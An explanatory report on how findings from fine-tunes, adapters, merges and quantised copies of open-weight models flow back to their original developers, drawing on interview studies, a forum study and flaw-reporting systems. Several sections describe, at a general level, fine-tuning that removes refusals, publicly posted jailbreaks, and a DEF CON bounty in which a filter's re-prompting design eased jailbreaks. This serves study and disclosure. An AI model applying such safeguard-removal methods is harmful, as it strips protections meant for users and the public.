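# Feedback from downstream modifications of open-weight models to their original developers

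## What counts as a downstream modification and as feedback

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as files, as Meta did with Llama 2, Alibaba with Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download. The developer of such a model may still keep its training data and code private.

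Anyone who has a model's files can change them. The organisation that trained and released the model is its original developer, anyone who changes it is a downstream developer, and the changed model is a derivative. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of developers from 14 open projects, reports that Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, hosts almost two million of them. Downstream developers teach models new languages and shrink them to run on a laptop. Casper and colleagues note that in thousands of cases they have also trained away a model's safeguards, meaning the training or data selection the original developer used to try to prevent the model from giving harmful help. Downstream developers learn things that the original developer may not know, such as a prompt that gets past the safeguards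 or a cheaper way to train. Feedback means passing such findings back to the original developer.

### Kinds of derivative

A downstream developer makes a fine-tune by training the original model further on new data, such as medical dialogues or instructions in Polish. This training may change any of the weights, and the developer saves a complete new set.

An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones, and training touches only those. The usual form is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a single weight matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns. A full fine-tune may change all 16,777,216 of its values. A low-rank adapter writes the change as the product of two thin matrices:

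W' = W + BA

Here B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and 16 is the rank of the update. Training adjusts only B and A, which together hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 values, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million. For a square matrix with n rows and an update of rank r, the fraction is 2r/n, so halving the rank halves the number of values to train. But every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions.

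A downstream developer can distribute the adapter matrices B and A as a small separate file, or permanently add their product BA to the original weights W. The merged derivative then looks from outside like any other fine-tune. Two rank-16 adapter updates can sum to a rank-32 update, and 256 rank-16 updates could in principle change a 4096-row matrix in every direction.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually descendants of the same original. If W₁ and W₂ are two fine-tunes of W, a simple merge is

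W' = W + a(W₁ − W) + b(W₂ − W)

where a and b set how much of each to include; with both at one half, the result is the plain average of W₁ and W₂. The quantity in brackets, derivative minus original, is the weight difference, which researchers also call a task vector and have tried to use for carrying improvements from one model into another.

A quantised copy holds the same weights at lower precision. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Making the copy requires no training, but the rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, so a quantised copy is also a derivative. Many models on public repositories have gone through several of these operations in sequence, such as a fine-tune, then a merge, then quantisation. The chain from such a model back to the original is its lineage.

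Linåker and colleagues also count distilled models as derivatives. In distillation, a developer trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate the outputs of the first. The two models may share no weights, in which case no weight difference between them can be computed. The measures below require a definition based on weights, and under that definition a distilled model is a new model rather than a derivative.

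### Measures of closeness

How much a finding about a derivative reveals about the original plausibly depends on how similar the two are, and "similar" has at least four meanings here.

Weight distance is the size of the weight difference relative to the size of the original weights:

‖W' − W‖ / ‖W‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A distance of 0.01 means the change is 1% as large as the thing it changes.

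The rank of the update is the number of independent directions in which a matrix has changed, regardless of the size of the change. It is at most 16 for the adapter above. For a quantised copy, it is generally as high as the matrix allows, even though the rounding errors may be tiny, because they follow no common pattern.

Behavioural distance ignores the weights and compares outputs. Give both models the same prompt and the same answer text. At each position in the answer, the original assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the derivative assigns a probability q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that position is

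KL = Σ p log(p / q)

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as the derivative gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the original. The behavioural distance is the mean of this quantity over all positions and over a fixed set of prompts.

Behavioural distance depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and measuring it on everyday prompts gives almost no evidence about safeguards. If, for the first token of the answer to a dangerous request, the original model puts probability 0.99 on a refusal and 0.01 on compliance, while the derivative puts 0.5 on each, the divergence at that token is 0.64 (in natural-log units). If that request is placed among 99 harmless ones on which the models agree exactly, the mean first-token divergence drops to 0.006, even though the derivative refuses the dangerous request only about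 half as often.

Structural compatibility is whether two models are similar enough in structure to be compared. They need the same architecture, meaning the same layers and matrices of the same shapes, or the subtraction W' − W has no meaning. They also need the same tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, or the probabilities p and q cover different lists of tokens. A fair comparison also needs the right chat template for each model, the fixed pattern of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply, because changing the template may change behaviour independently of the weights. Unlike the other measures, structural compatibility is mostly yes or no, and a mismatch in architecture or tokeniser can make the others impossible to compute.

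A modification with a small weight distance can still change the output greatly for some inputs. Suppose W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix of random entries, scaled so that an input of length 1 produces an output of length about 1. The size of W, ‖W‖, is then 64. An update of rank 1 and size 0.64 gives a weight distance of 1%. For a typical input of length 1, this update moves the output by about 0.01, but for an input exactly along the one direction the update responds to, it moves the output by 0.64. If the same 1% were random noise spread over the whole matrix, no input of length 1 would move the output by more than about 0.02.

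Real weight matrices are not random, and a model has many layers, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Training does, however, favour such directions, because it changes weights in the ways that most affect the training examples. Text generation can then amplify the effect. If refusal and compliance are almost equally likely in the first few tokens, a slight shift decides which one the model starts with, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning elicited harmful behaviour from models that had been relatively safe on release, and some of that fine-tuning was benign in intent.

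Weights can also change substantially without changing behaviour. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, with the matching change in the next layer, leaves the network's computation exactly the same, but the weight distance for the reordered matrices can exceed 100%. Fine-tuning does not normally reorder units, but the possibility is another reason to measure behaviour directly.

### Two sorts of feedback and the steps they pass

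One kind of feedback is a report of a weakness, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard, a systematic error, or refusals that an hour of fine-tuning removes. The other kind is a technique or repair, such as a training method, a dataset, or modified weights that perform better. Downstream users also request documentation and wider access, but these requests fit neither category.

How closely the modified model must match the original depends on whether the feedback is a report of a weakness or a technique. A report of a weakness is a claim about the original model, so it is false if the downstream developer's own training introduced the fault. A technique, such as a better training recipe, may work on a model with a different architecture and no shared ancestry. The structures must match only when the repair takes the form of weights, such as an adapter.

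For either sort to do any good, six things have to happen.

1. Someone notices. A firm that tests its derivative on insurance claims will probably not find out how the model answers questions about pathogens.
2. Someone traces the finding to the original model. A fault may come from the new training data, from another model in a merge, from quantisation or from a wrong chat template. An improvement may come from the extra data and owe nothing to the new method.
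3. Someone reports it. Uploading a derivative tells the original developer nothing unless a member of its staff happens to look. Techniques have an easier time at this step, because the developer's researchers read papers whether or not anyone writes to them.
4. The original developer reproduces it on the original model. For a faulty answer this means running the same prompts on the released weights. For a safeguard that gives way under fine-tuning, it means repeating the fine-tuning. For a repair, it means applying the repair and checking that nothing else got worse.
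5. The developer acts on it, by correcting the model, by changing the training of the next one, or at least by adding a warning to the model card, the document that describes a model's origin, uses and limits.
6. Users receive the result.

Losses at these steps compound. If, hypothetically, half of all findings made it through each step, one in 64 would reach users. Evidence about a single step, such as a busy discussion forum, is therefore weak evidence about the whole chain.

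### Released copies stay released

Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones at the sixth step. When a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the weights there, and every user gets the new version with the next request. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after external evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

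*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes open-weight release as lacking an "undo" function. The developer can publish a patched version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have a reason to keep the old one. Suppose a repair prevents 90% of some kind of failure. On a hosted service, failures fall by 90%. If downstream users of an open-weight model move 30% of their usage to the repaired version, failures fall by 27%. The fall may be even smaller for deliberate misuse, since the misusers are in the other 70%.

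Derivatives make the delay longer. Each one contains the old weights or was trained to fit them, so the derivative's developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, or test whether the old adapter still works with it, before the repair can move down the lineage. Hosting companies ease the problem somewhat, because many people use open-weight models through them and they can withdraw or replace a version. Casper and colleagues accept that ending such service makes a model much less accessible, though existing copies remain in use. Feedback about a weakness may well mainly benefit the original developer's next model, whose training can take account of it from the start.

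### The flywheel and the memo

People expected modifications to flow back to the original developer before most of the evidence about this existed. Meta announced the first LLaMA model in February 2023, and its weights leaked within about a week. A Google employee then wrote an internal memo about what outsiders were doing with them. The consultancy SemiAnalysis published the memo that May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). In *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, Daniel (2023) names the writer as Luke Sernau and says that the memo circulated inside Google in early April.

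Sernau called Meta the one clear winner in a section headed "Owning the Ecosystem". He wrote that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" and that, because most of the new work used its architecture, there was "nothing stopping them from directly incorporating it into their products". He emphasized low-rank adapters, which cost around $100 to train and can be stacked, so that one model could accumulate improvements from many contributors. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and accept the loss of control.

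This argument is about capability and market position. Sernau listed models running on phones, fine-tuning on a laptop and faster progress per engineer. He also listed responsible release, a problem that he said outsiders had "obviated" because unrestricted models were available anyway. He did not suggest that Meta would learn about weaknesses. Even for techniques, "nothing stopping them" refers only to permission and technical fit, and Meta would still have to find, reproduce and test what strangers had made. Meta would also not be the only company to gain, since Google could read the same public repositories, as Sernau urged it to. He wrote when the first LLaMA derivatives were about a month old. Patel and Ahmad added that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

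Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known statement of the idea in an August 2024 interview with the start-up community South Park Commons. Linåker and colleagues quote him as wanting everyone to use Llama, because the more people do, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better". The flywheel is an image of use leading to improvement, which leads to more use. In the quoted remark, he does not say how use would improve Llama. Bug reports and borrowed techniques could do it, but so could outside programmers who make Llama run faster, without Meta learning anything about its weaknesses.

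He had also drawn an analogy between the safety of models and that of software. On Meta's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2023, he told investors that "open sourcing improves our models" and that open-source software is typically safer because of the community's feedback and scrutiny (Meta, 2024). Seger and colleagues had already disputed this analogy, arguing that safety flaws take more time and resources to find in large models than in software, and that the fixes are often neither straightforward nor easy to implement.

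Zuckerberg has since qualified his position. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reports that he cited risks from superintelligence as a reason for caution. In August 2026 he again argued for open source, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he cited the danger of concentrated control over AI. That argument would hold whether or not any feedback reached Meta. Linåker and colleagues regard the flywheel remark and the memo as largely anecdotal evidence of why companies release models, and asked developers directly.

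## What developers say they learn from others' modifications

Linåker and colleagues questioned 17 developers from 14 projects that publish language models, including Meta's Llama, the Polish Bielik models and Masakhane, a research collective for African languages. Several of the projects are downstream developers as well as original ones. For example, AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built the later versions of its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on Llama and Google's Gemma. Companies in the region have since fine-tuned SEA-LION for their own products.

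### How the researchers chose their interviewees

To find interviewees, the researchers first searched Hugging Face for text-generation models in families whose original model had more than 100 derivatives. They kept the 250 models with the most downloads over the previous 30 days and ranked them by downloads and number of discussion threads. Six of the 17 interviewees came from this list. It contained no community-run projects, so the researchers used their own knowledge of the field to recruit the other 11. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. A second researcher reviewed the coding of each interview, and the interviewees had a chance to check the results.

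Linåker and colleagues acknowledge that this method favours successful projects with a lot of visible collaboration, and that interviewees may have misremembered events or described their own practices too kindly. Both biases should make contact with downstream developers look more common than it is, so when these interviewees report little of it, the typical project probably has even less. The researchers also did not separately interview people who only use or modify models, so anyone in that group whose bug report went unanswered had no chance to say so.

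### Contact before release

The study divides a model's life into three stages: pre-training, when the model learns from a very large body of text; post-training, when the developer teaches it to follow instructions and adds safeguards; and reuse after release. The most direct exchanges that interviewees described took place in the first two stages, while the developer could still change the model.

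Among downstream developers, AI Singapore came closest to having a regular channel to an original developer. It talked to Meta's Llama team through private Slack channels and got early access to models. It worked more closely with Google, and the two built SEA-LION v4 together. AI Singapore discussed particular features with the companies, as well as their plans for future models. It said it did this because everyone gains if all models better represent Southeast Asia's languages and cultures. Linåker and colleagues do not report what Meta or Google changed in their own models as a result.

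Few downstream developers have such access. A developer at Ai2, the American non-profit institute that develops the OLMo models, said that companies guard their training methods closely. The developer added that informal conversations were fairly easy to arrange but formal collaborations were much harder.

During post-training, Hugging Face gave several start-ups an intermediate version of its small model SmolLM to test. They reported back before Hugging Face finished and released the instruction-following version. Feedback before release avoids the problem of old copies staying in circulation, because the public has not yet downloaded the model. But it comes from a few partners the developer has picked, and they can find only what shows up in a short trial.

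### Contact after release

Once a model is public, far more people work on it, but the original developer hears from a smaller share of them. Linåker and colleagues found little direct contact between original developers and the makers of derivatives. Most of what the researchers call collaboration at this stage is people downloading a model from a platform and building on it independently.

Feedback reaches the original developers through GitHub issues, Hugging Face discussion pages, Discord servers and Reddit. The interviewees valued it, but the researchers describe it as "reactive rather than proactive". They do not define the phrase. Their examples suggest that people write in when they run into a problem, and that the original developers seldom look for what others have found.

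Meta's interviewee estimated that people had fine-tuned and re-uploaded about 60,000 versions of Llama. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take one employee 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, and ten minutes is not enough to test a model. A company with this many versions to review has to rely on a filter, such as downloads, published papers or personal contacts, and it doesn't learn about the versions the filter misses.

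Two derivatives described in the interviews illustrate the distance between original developers and the people who modify their models. Volunteers from the community around Aya, a family of multilingual models from the research lab Cohere for AI, built a version called Maya that also handles images, without active involvement from the lab's core team. Masakhane's interviewee described Lugha-Llama, a fine-tune of Llama for 20 African languages that beat the original on a multilingual knowledge test. Meta might well want to know how the makers of Lugha-Llama did that, but the interview account does not indicate whether anyone at Meta looked.

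Sometimes a project has wound down by the time others modify its model, so few people remain to receive feedback. More than 1,000 volunteers took part in the BigScience Workshop, which made BLOOM, and other developers added languages to the model after most of the workshop's projects had ended. An Ant Group developer said that many open AI projects last only a month or two. Meta turned down the same developer, an applicant from mainland China, for access to Llama.

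A few projects collect feedback systematically. AI Singapore set up a team to identify users' needs and gather their comments in a more structured way. The SpeakLeash Foundation, which makes Bielik, gave its model a public interface where Polish speakers could try it and suggest improvements. Ai2's developer wanted more help of this kind, especially with languages the team does not speak. These arrangements mostly gather feedback from people who use the original model. People who have changed the weights know different things, such as which abilities a fine-tune damages or how much data it takes to remove a refusal, but none of the projects described a routine for asking them about this.

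### Reuse, borrowed data and faulty tokens

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) published Infinity Instruct, a dataset it had made to post-train its own models. BAAI's interviewee said outside developers used it to post-train more than 130 models within three months. She was pleased with this "open source cycle", in which people take the data, improve their models and publish them in turn.

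The figure of 130 measures reuse. To learn which parts of the data helped and which did harm, BAAI would have to test those models or hear from their makers, and the interviewee mentioned neither. The models also might not be derived from BAAI's own, since anyone can apply a dataset to any model. Linåker and colleagues count this as collaboration because their definition includes indirect reuse as long as the results return to the public pool. That definition is reasonable for their purpose, but it allows a project to count as highly collaborative even if its developers learn nothing new.

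Ai2 benefited more from what others published. Its interviewee said that datasets and new models had been built on Ai2's open models, and gave the example of the Persona project, which generated descriptions of imaginary people to make synthetic training data more varied. Ai2 used the technique, which the interviewee called "a big unblocker for the team". Because it came as data and a method, it did not matter whether anyone's weights resembled Ai2's.

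The interviewee's other example began with "glitch tokens", which can make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways when they appear in a prompt. A developer sets a model's vocabulary of tokens before the main training starts. If a token then hardly ever occurs in the training text, training hardly adjusts the weights that represent it. In "Fishing for Magikarp", Land and Bartolo traced glitch tokens at least partly to this lack of training. Their explanation is much easier to check on a model whose training text is public, as Ai2's is, because anyone can count how often a token occurs.

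Ai2's developer said that the paper, which reported faults in existing models, was not a direct contribution. But the team learned from it that the choice of vocabulary may affect the stability of a training run, and it led to work that "made our models better". The developer did not say how much the later models improved.

But Land and Bartolo studied released models and did not need to modify them. The case is good evidence that a developer can gain from publishing weights and training data, but weak evidence that developers get anything back from fine-tunes, adapters and merges. It also does little to show whether a derivative's closeness to the original matters. Linåker and colleagues do not compare close derivatives with distant ones, and their recommendations do not address the subject.

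Developers may also be wrong about where their ideas come from. Former BigScience volunteers took code and techniques to the companies Mistral and Cohere, and a method that arrives with a new colleague may not look like outside feedback. Even a bug fix can be hard to credit to one group. Ai2's team found and reported an error in how PyTorch, a widely used programming library, shuffles numbers. Developers at answer.ai found the same error and described it in a technical report, and the Ai2 interviewee remembered that it was then fixed in about 48 hours. Ideas about training leave no bug report, so an interviewee can easily forget an outside source, or thank the community for something the team would have worked out anyway.

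### Code goes back more easily than weights

Most of the direct contributions from outsiders described in these interviews were software. The company SynthLabs extended GPT-NeoX, a training library from the research collective EleutherAI, so that it could train models on human preferences. SynthLabs wrote the code for its own use, then worked with EleutherAI to add it to the main version. Another group adapted the library to an American supercomputer and contributed those changes too. A developer of Korean language models gave Ai2 faster data tools.

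A proposed change to software may be only a few dozen lines, which a maintainer can read, test and merge into the next release. A fine-tune changes billions of weights, and nobody can tell what the changes do by reading them. The same training run may have improved legal answers and damaged arithmetic, and only broad testing would reveal it. Linåker and colleagues make a related distinction, describing software frameworks as modular, meaning that people can work on separate parts, and model development as tightly coupled.

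Outsiders often raise practical matters, even about code. The Ant Group developer said people rarely asked about reproducing the team's results but often asked how to read its code, which the team then revised.

### What the users of r/LocalLLaMA build

r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own machines, shows the other side of the exchange. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 relevant to their questions, and read the most-discussed threads. They report two different sizes for this sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The second fits their other figures of 5,647 users and an average of 2.62 comments per user. One researcher coded all the threads, and the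 team held regular discussions.

Users post fine-tunes, quantised copies, datasets, programs for running models, and applications such as a phone app for chatting with a model offline. Many of these are unfinished, and commenters point out what is missing. Lee and colleagues describe a member who published a fine-tune called WizardVicunaLM and a new training method, but lacked the computing power to apply the method to larger models. Commenters asked for other sizes. Several members then donated computing time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared quantised copies.

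This feedback went to the maker of the derivative, and the original developer had no part in it. The original developer also had no part when members pooled their tests of how much quality a model loses at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. The results could interest the company that trained the model, but members produced them to help each other choose a file to download.

The work that lasts longest mostly doesn't depend on any particular model, because a fine-tune loses much of its value when a better original appears. Forum members especially praised tools such as llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and GGUF, a file format that ended a series of compatibility problems. Lee and colleagues report that companies have already built llama.cpp into commercial products. One forum member listed it among the projects that Meta "didn't have to create."

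Information from the forum can still reach original developers, because some of them may read it. Lee and colleagues note that leading figures in the industry trust it as a source on new models, and cite a 2023 post in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named its comments section as one of only two evaluations he trusted. In one thread about a future version of Google's Gemma, users asked for more languages, personas they could define themselves, and less strict content filters. Lee and colleagues do not report whether Google acted on any of these requests.

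One forum member wrote that the data OpenAI collects from ChatGPT users is far beyond what companies with open models can get, and called for a "renaissance in feedback loops". A company that hosts its own model can see what people ask and where the answers fail. When someone runs a model on a laptop to keep their data private, the developer sees neither, and many forum members used open models for that privacy.

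Lee and colleagues suggest that original developers should make new models work with popular tools from the first day and publish official tests of quantised versions. They expect that users would then spend less time on repairs and more on new ideas, and that developers would benefit in return. This benefit is plausible but still a prediction, because their data come from a period when developers mostly did not do this. They also chose the threads with the most comments, so they probably missed reports of weaknesses that drew little discussion, such as a precise bug report that got two replies and then a fix.

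### Reports about safety

In their interviews with original developers, Linåker and colleagues found responsible development and safety "largely absent" apart from copyright and data licences, and called the absence striking. One of the few exceptions was a SpeakLeash survey that gathered over 60,000 responses on toxic language in Polish. Developers may have received reports of broken safeguards or dangerous answers without mentioning them, since the interview guide covered collaboration, motives and governance. The researchers recommend that open developers build shared tools to counter malicious fine-tuning and detect misuse.

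Such reports might be rare because many forum members regard the safeguards themselves as the defect. Lee and colleagues assigned 34 passages to the theme of censorship. In 26 of them, members argued that models should not be censored, and in the other eight, that uncensored models give a truer picture of people. Fine-tunes without refusals are popular for horror stories and erotic role-play. A member who finds a quick way to remove refusals will probably publish it as an achievement, without intending to report a weakness. The original developer can learn from that publication only by finding it and recognizing the weakness it reveals.

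Companies that build products have more reason to worry. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who put pre-trained models into software. They compared 16 interviews and 86 survey responses with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. They contacted 667 Hugging Face users, of whom 13 attended an interview, then added five people from their own network and later discarded two interviews. Some participants used models through another company's service, so the study covers a wider group than the makers of derivatives.

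Survey respondents rated every safety issue as important, with averages above 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The contents of fine-tuning data scored highest, at 4.56. Safety practices were more uneven. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees said they tested their models for safety, and nine collected feedback on safety from their users. When the survey asked how often respondents followed eight safety practices, on a scale from 1 to 4, collecting user feedback scored lowest, at 2.86. The gap is modest, as the highest score was 3.25, but collecting user feedback is the first step in the feedback chain.

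Gao and colleagues sorted all the interviewees' safety practices into 15 kinds, none of which is reporting a problem to the original developer, whether through a formal channel or a forum post. Interviewees had a chance to mention reporting, because one question asked what they would do next after identifying a safety concern in deployment. The 15 kinds condense 100 more detailed codes, so one or two people's mentions of it may have been absorbed into a broader category, but it was evidently not common. Instead, interviewees filtered the model's inputs and outputs, refined the model further or improved their data, all of which can solve the problem for one product without changing the original model.

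Half of the interviewees also said they relied on companies to follow good safety practice. If those companies in turn rely on users to report problems, there will be some faults that nobody looks for.

The incident data also point to the difficulty of tracing a fault to its source. Gao and colleagues linked 440 of the 874 incidents to unreliable models and 283 to harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and an incident could fall into several categories. They linked 66 to fine-tuning data and only four to pre-training data. Pre-training data may cause few incidents, but the entries rest largely on news coverage, and a journalist can describe a chatbot's offensive answer without being able to tell which stage of training produced it. An original developer who reads the database will therefore learn about many failures but seldom whether its own model was responsible.

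Downstream developers face the same problem with less information. Survey respondents rated poor documentation at 4.26 out of 5 as a challenge, tied with a shortage of staff for the highest rating. Gao and colleagues ask the developers of pre-trained models to document them better, mainly so that others can use them safely, but this could also improve feedback. A firm that knows how the original model scored on a safety test can run the same test on its fine-tune. If the score has fallen, the firm has reason to check its own training before blaming the original model.

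## Reporting channels, licence terms and legal duties

A downstream developer who traces a fault to the original model can post about it publicly, fill in the original developer's report form, or go to an organisation that passes reports between companies. Few licences or laws require such a report.

### Discussion pages and issue trackers

Models on Hugging Face have discussion pages, and projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, have issue trackers. Anyone with an account can usually post there. Posts have no required content and can describe a fault that someone found in a derivative.

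The page for a fine-tune belongs to the person who uploaded it. If a user complains there that a medical chatbot invents drug doses, the complaint goes to the chatbot's maker. The original developer hears about it only if the maker passes it on or someone posts again on the original model's page. A simple count of posts on these pages would mix reports from people who had modified the model with questions about how to install it.

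Public posts are also a poor way to report dangerous faults. If a post contains a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), attackers can read it too. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because the right private channel is hard to find.

### Developers' own forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been hurt yet. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

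The table lists seven of the 12 systems. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University handles reports of security faults that affect several companies. ATLAS is a project run by the American non-profit MITRE on attacks against AI systems.

| Reporting system | Systems covered | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
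|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's own | Yes | 5 |
| Google (AI vulnerability programme) | Google's own | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI (content reports) | OpenAI's own | No | 6–9 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's own | No | 4 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Yes | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | 15 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | 7 |

Each of the four company forms accepts reports only about that company's own systems. Google and OpenAI have both released open-weight models, so a downstream developer who reproduces a fault on the released weights can at least argue that the form covers it. A fault seen only in the developer's own fine-tune looks to the company like a problem with someone else's product. None of the 12 systems belongs to Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so the comparison gives little evidence about the companies behind many popular open-weight models.

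Companies told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A useful report about a derivative would need further details, such as which original model it came from, what data the downstream developer trained it on and whether anyone had quantised it. Without these, the original developer would have to guess whether its own model caused the fault.

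Many of the flaw researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms existed. A small firm that fine-tunes a model for insurance claims is even less likely to know. The comparison covers the design of the forms, not the number of reports submitted, so it cannot show how often people use them to report faults found in derivative models.

### A bounty on an open model

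In August 2024, Ai2 offered a bounty to people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, for finding flaws in its OLMo model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports over two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The organisers counted behaviour as a flaw if it fell outside OLMo's stated purpose and scope. They had deliberately overstated the claims in its model card, and participants tried to show where the model fell short of them. A panel from Ai2 and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card.

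The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the participant had shown a single bad answer and the panel wanted evidence of a pattern. When a program's outputs are random, one bad answer may be due to chance. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) had described a similar problem at AI companies, where reports often concern tricks that do not scale. The panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel at first refused his single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but he kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate patterns and earned $2,350.

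Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the model card could be read as supporting this. Ai2, the original developer, changed the card during the event to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues also expected the reports to benefit the next versions of the model, but this was still a prediction when they wrote.

Even at an event that the developer ran, it was hard to tell which component was at fault. Participants tested OLMo together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harm. The panel discovered that when WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected this arrangement, which participants could not see. A downstream developer who adds their own filters to a model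 may have the same difficulty.

The bounty did not cover derivatives, and its definition of a flaw would fit them badly. If a developer does not claim in the model card that refusals will survive fine-tuning, showing that an hour of fine-tuning removes them does not contradict the card. A developer could bring such findings into scope by stating how much further training its safeguards should withstand.

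Judging the reports also took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each assessment to a small peer review, and doubt the event would have succeeded without staff to help participants in person. A company that invited reports on thousands of derivatives would need a much bigger panel, or strict rules about which reports it reads.

### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, the person who finds a flaw tells the affected companies first and publishes only after they have had time to respond. A coordinator such as CERT can contact several companies at once. CERT accepts reports about any system, which in principle includes modified versions of open-weight models.

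Sharing reports between developers could be useful when one jailbreak works on several original models. Eight of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared coordinate with other organisations in some way, but they found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors. Someone who finds such a jailbreak often has to fill in a separate form for each company.

To reduce this work, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send a report to many recipients. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the form directs to the proper authorities. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable file. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests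 sending it to the model's developer and to relevant coordinators and databases.

When a report concerns a derivative, this routing helps the original developer only if the report also identifies the original model. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws spreading through fine-tuning to future work, and they have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports.

Keeping a flaw secret before publishing it is less useful for open-weight models, because the delay is meant to let a fix reach users and many copies will never be fixed. The delay still gives the original developer time to warn hosting companies and change how it trains its next model.

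### Ai2's Derivative Impact Reports

A licence could require people who modify a model to report back to its developer. Ai2 tried something close to this with its ImpACT licences, announced in its August 2023 newsletter (AI2, 2023). The licences sorted models and datasets into three levels of risk, with stricter terms for higher levels.

The second version of AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) required anyone about to release a derivative to tell AI2 its intended uses, either by completing a Derivative Impact Report or by sending similar information in writing. AI2 could publish this information. AI2 said the form took a few minutes and asked for basic details such as a name, an email address and the intended use. It told people to file again after any substantial update and to post the completed report publicly.

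Dumas, Nam and colleagues, in *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, add energy use, funding and data origin to the list of topics. They wanted the public to see what went into new models and, later, to compare intended with actual uses. To encourage honest answers, the licence ended for anyone who sued another party over the contents of that party's report.

These reports were about the derivative. Neither the low-risk licence nor Ai2's summary of the form lists weaknesses in the original model as something to report. Developers also had to file before release, when they had finished their own training but had heard little from users, which would have limited what they could report.

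For the highest risk level, AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* allowed people to make derivatives only for internal use, so there were no public releases to report. AI2 would therefore have received the least information about modifications of whatever it considered most dangerous.

It is unclear whether anyone filed a Derivative Impact Report. Ai2 said only that it planned to show them on its website. Few people who modified its main models would have had to file one, because Ai2 released OLMo under other terms. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, lists the OLMo models and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and only the training dataset, Dolma, under ImpACT. VentureBeat's *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift* quotes Ai2 as saying that all the weights were under Apache 2.0. However, Hugging Face offered at least one Ai2 model under the medium-risk licence.

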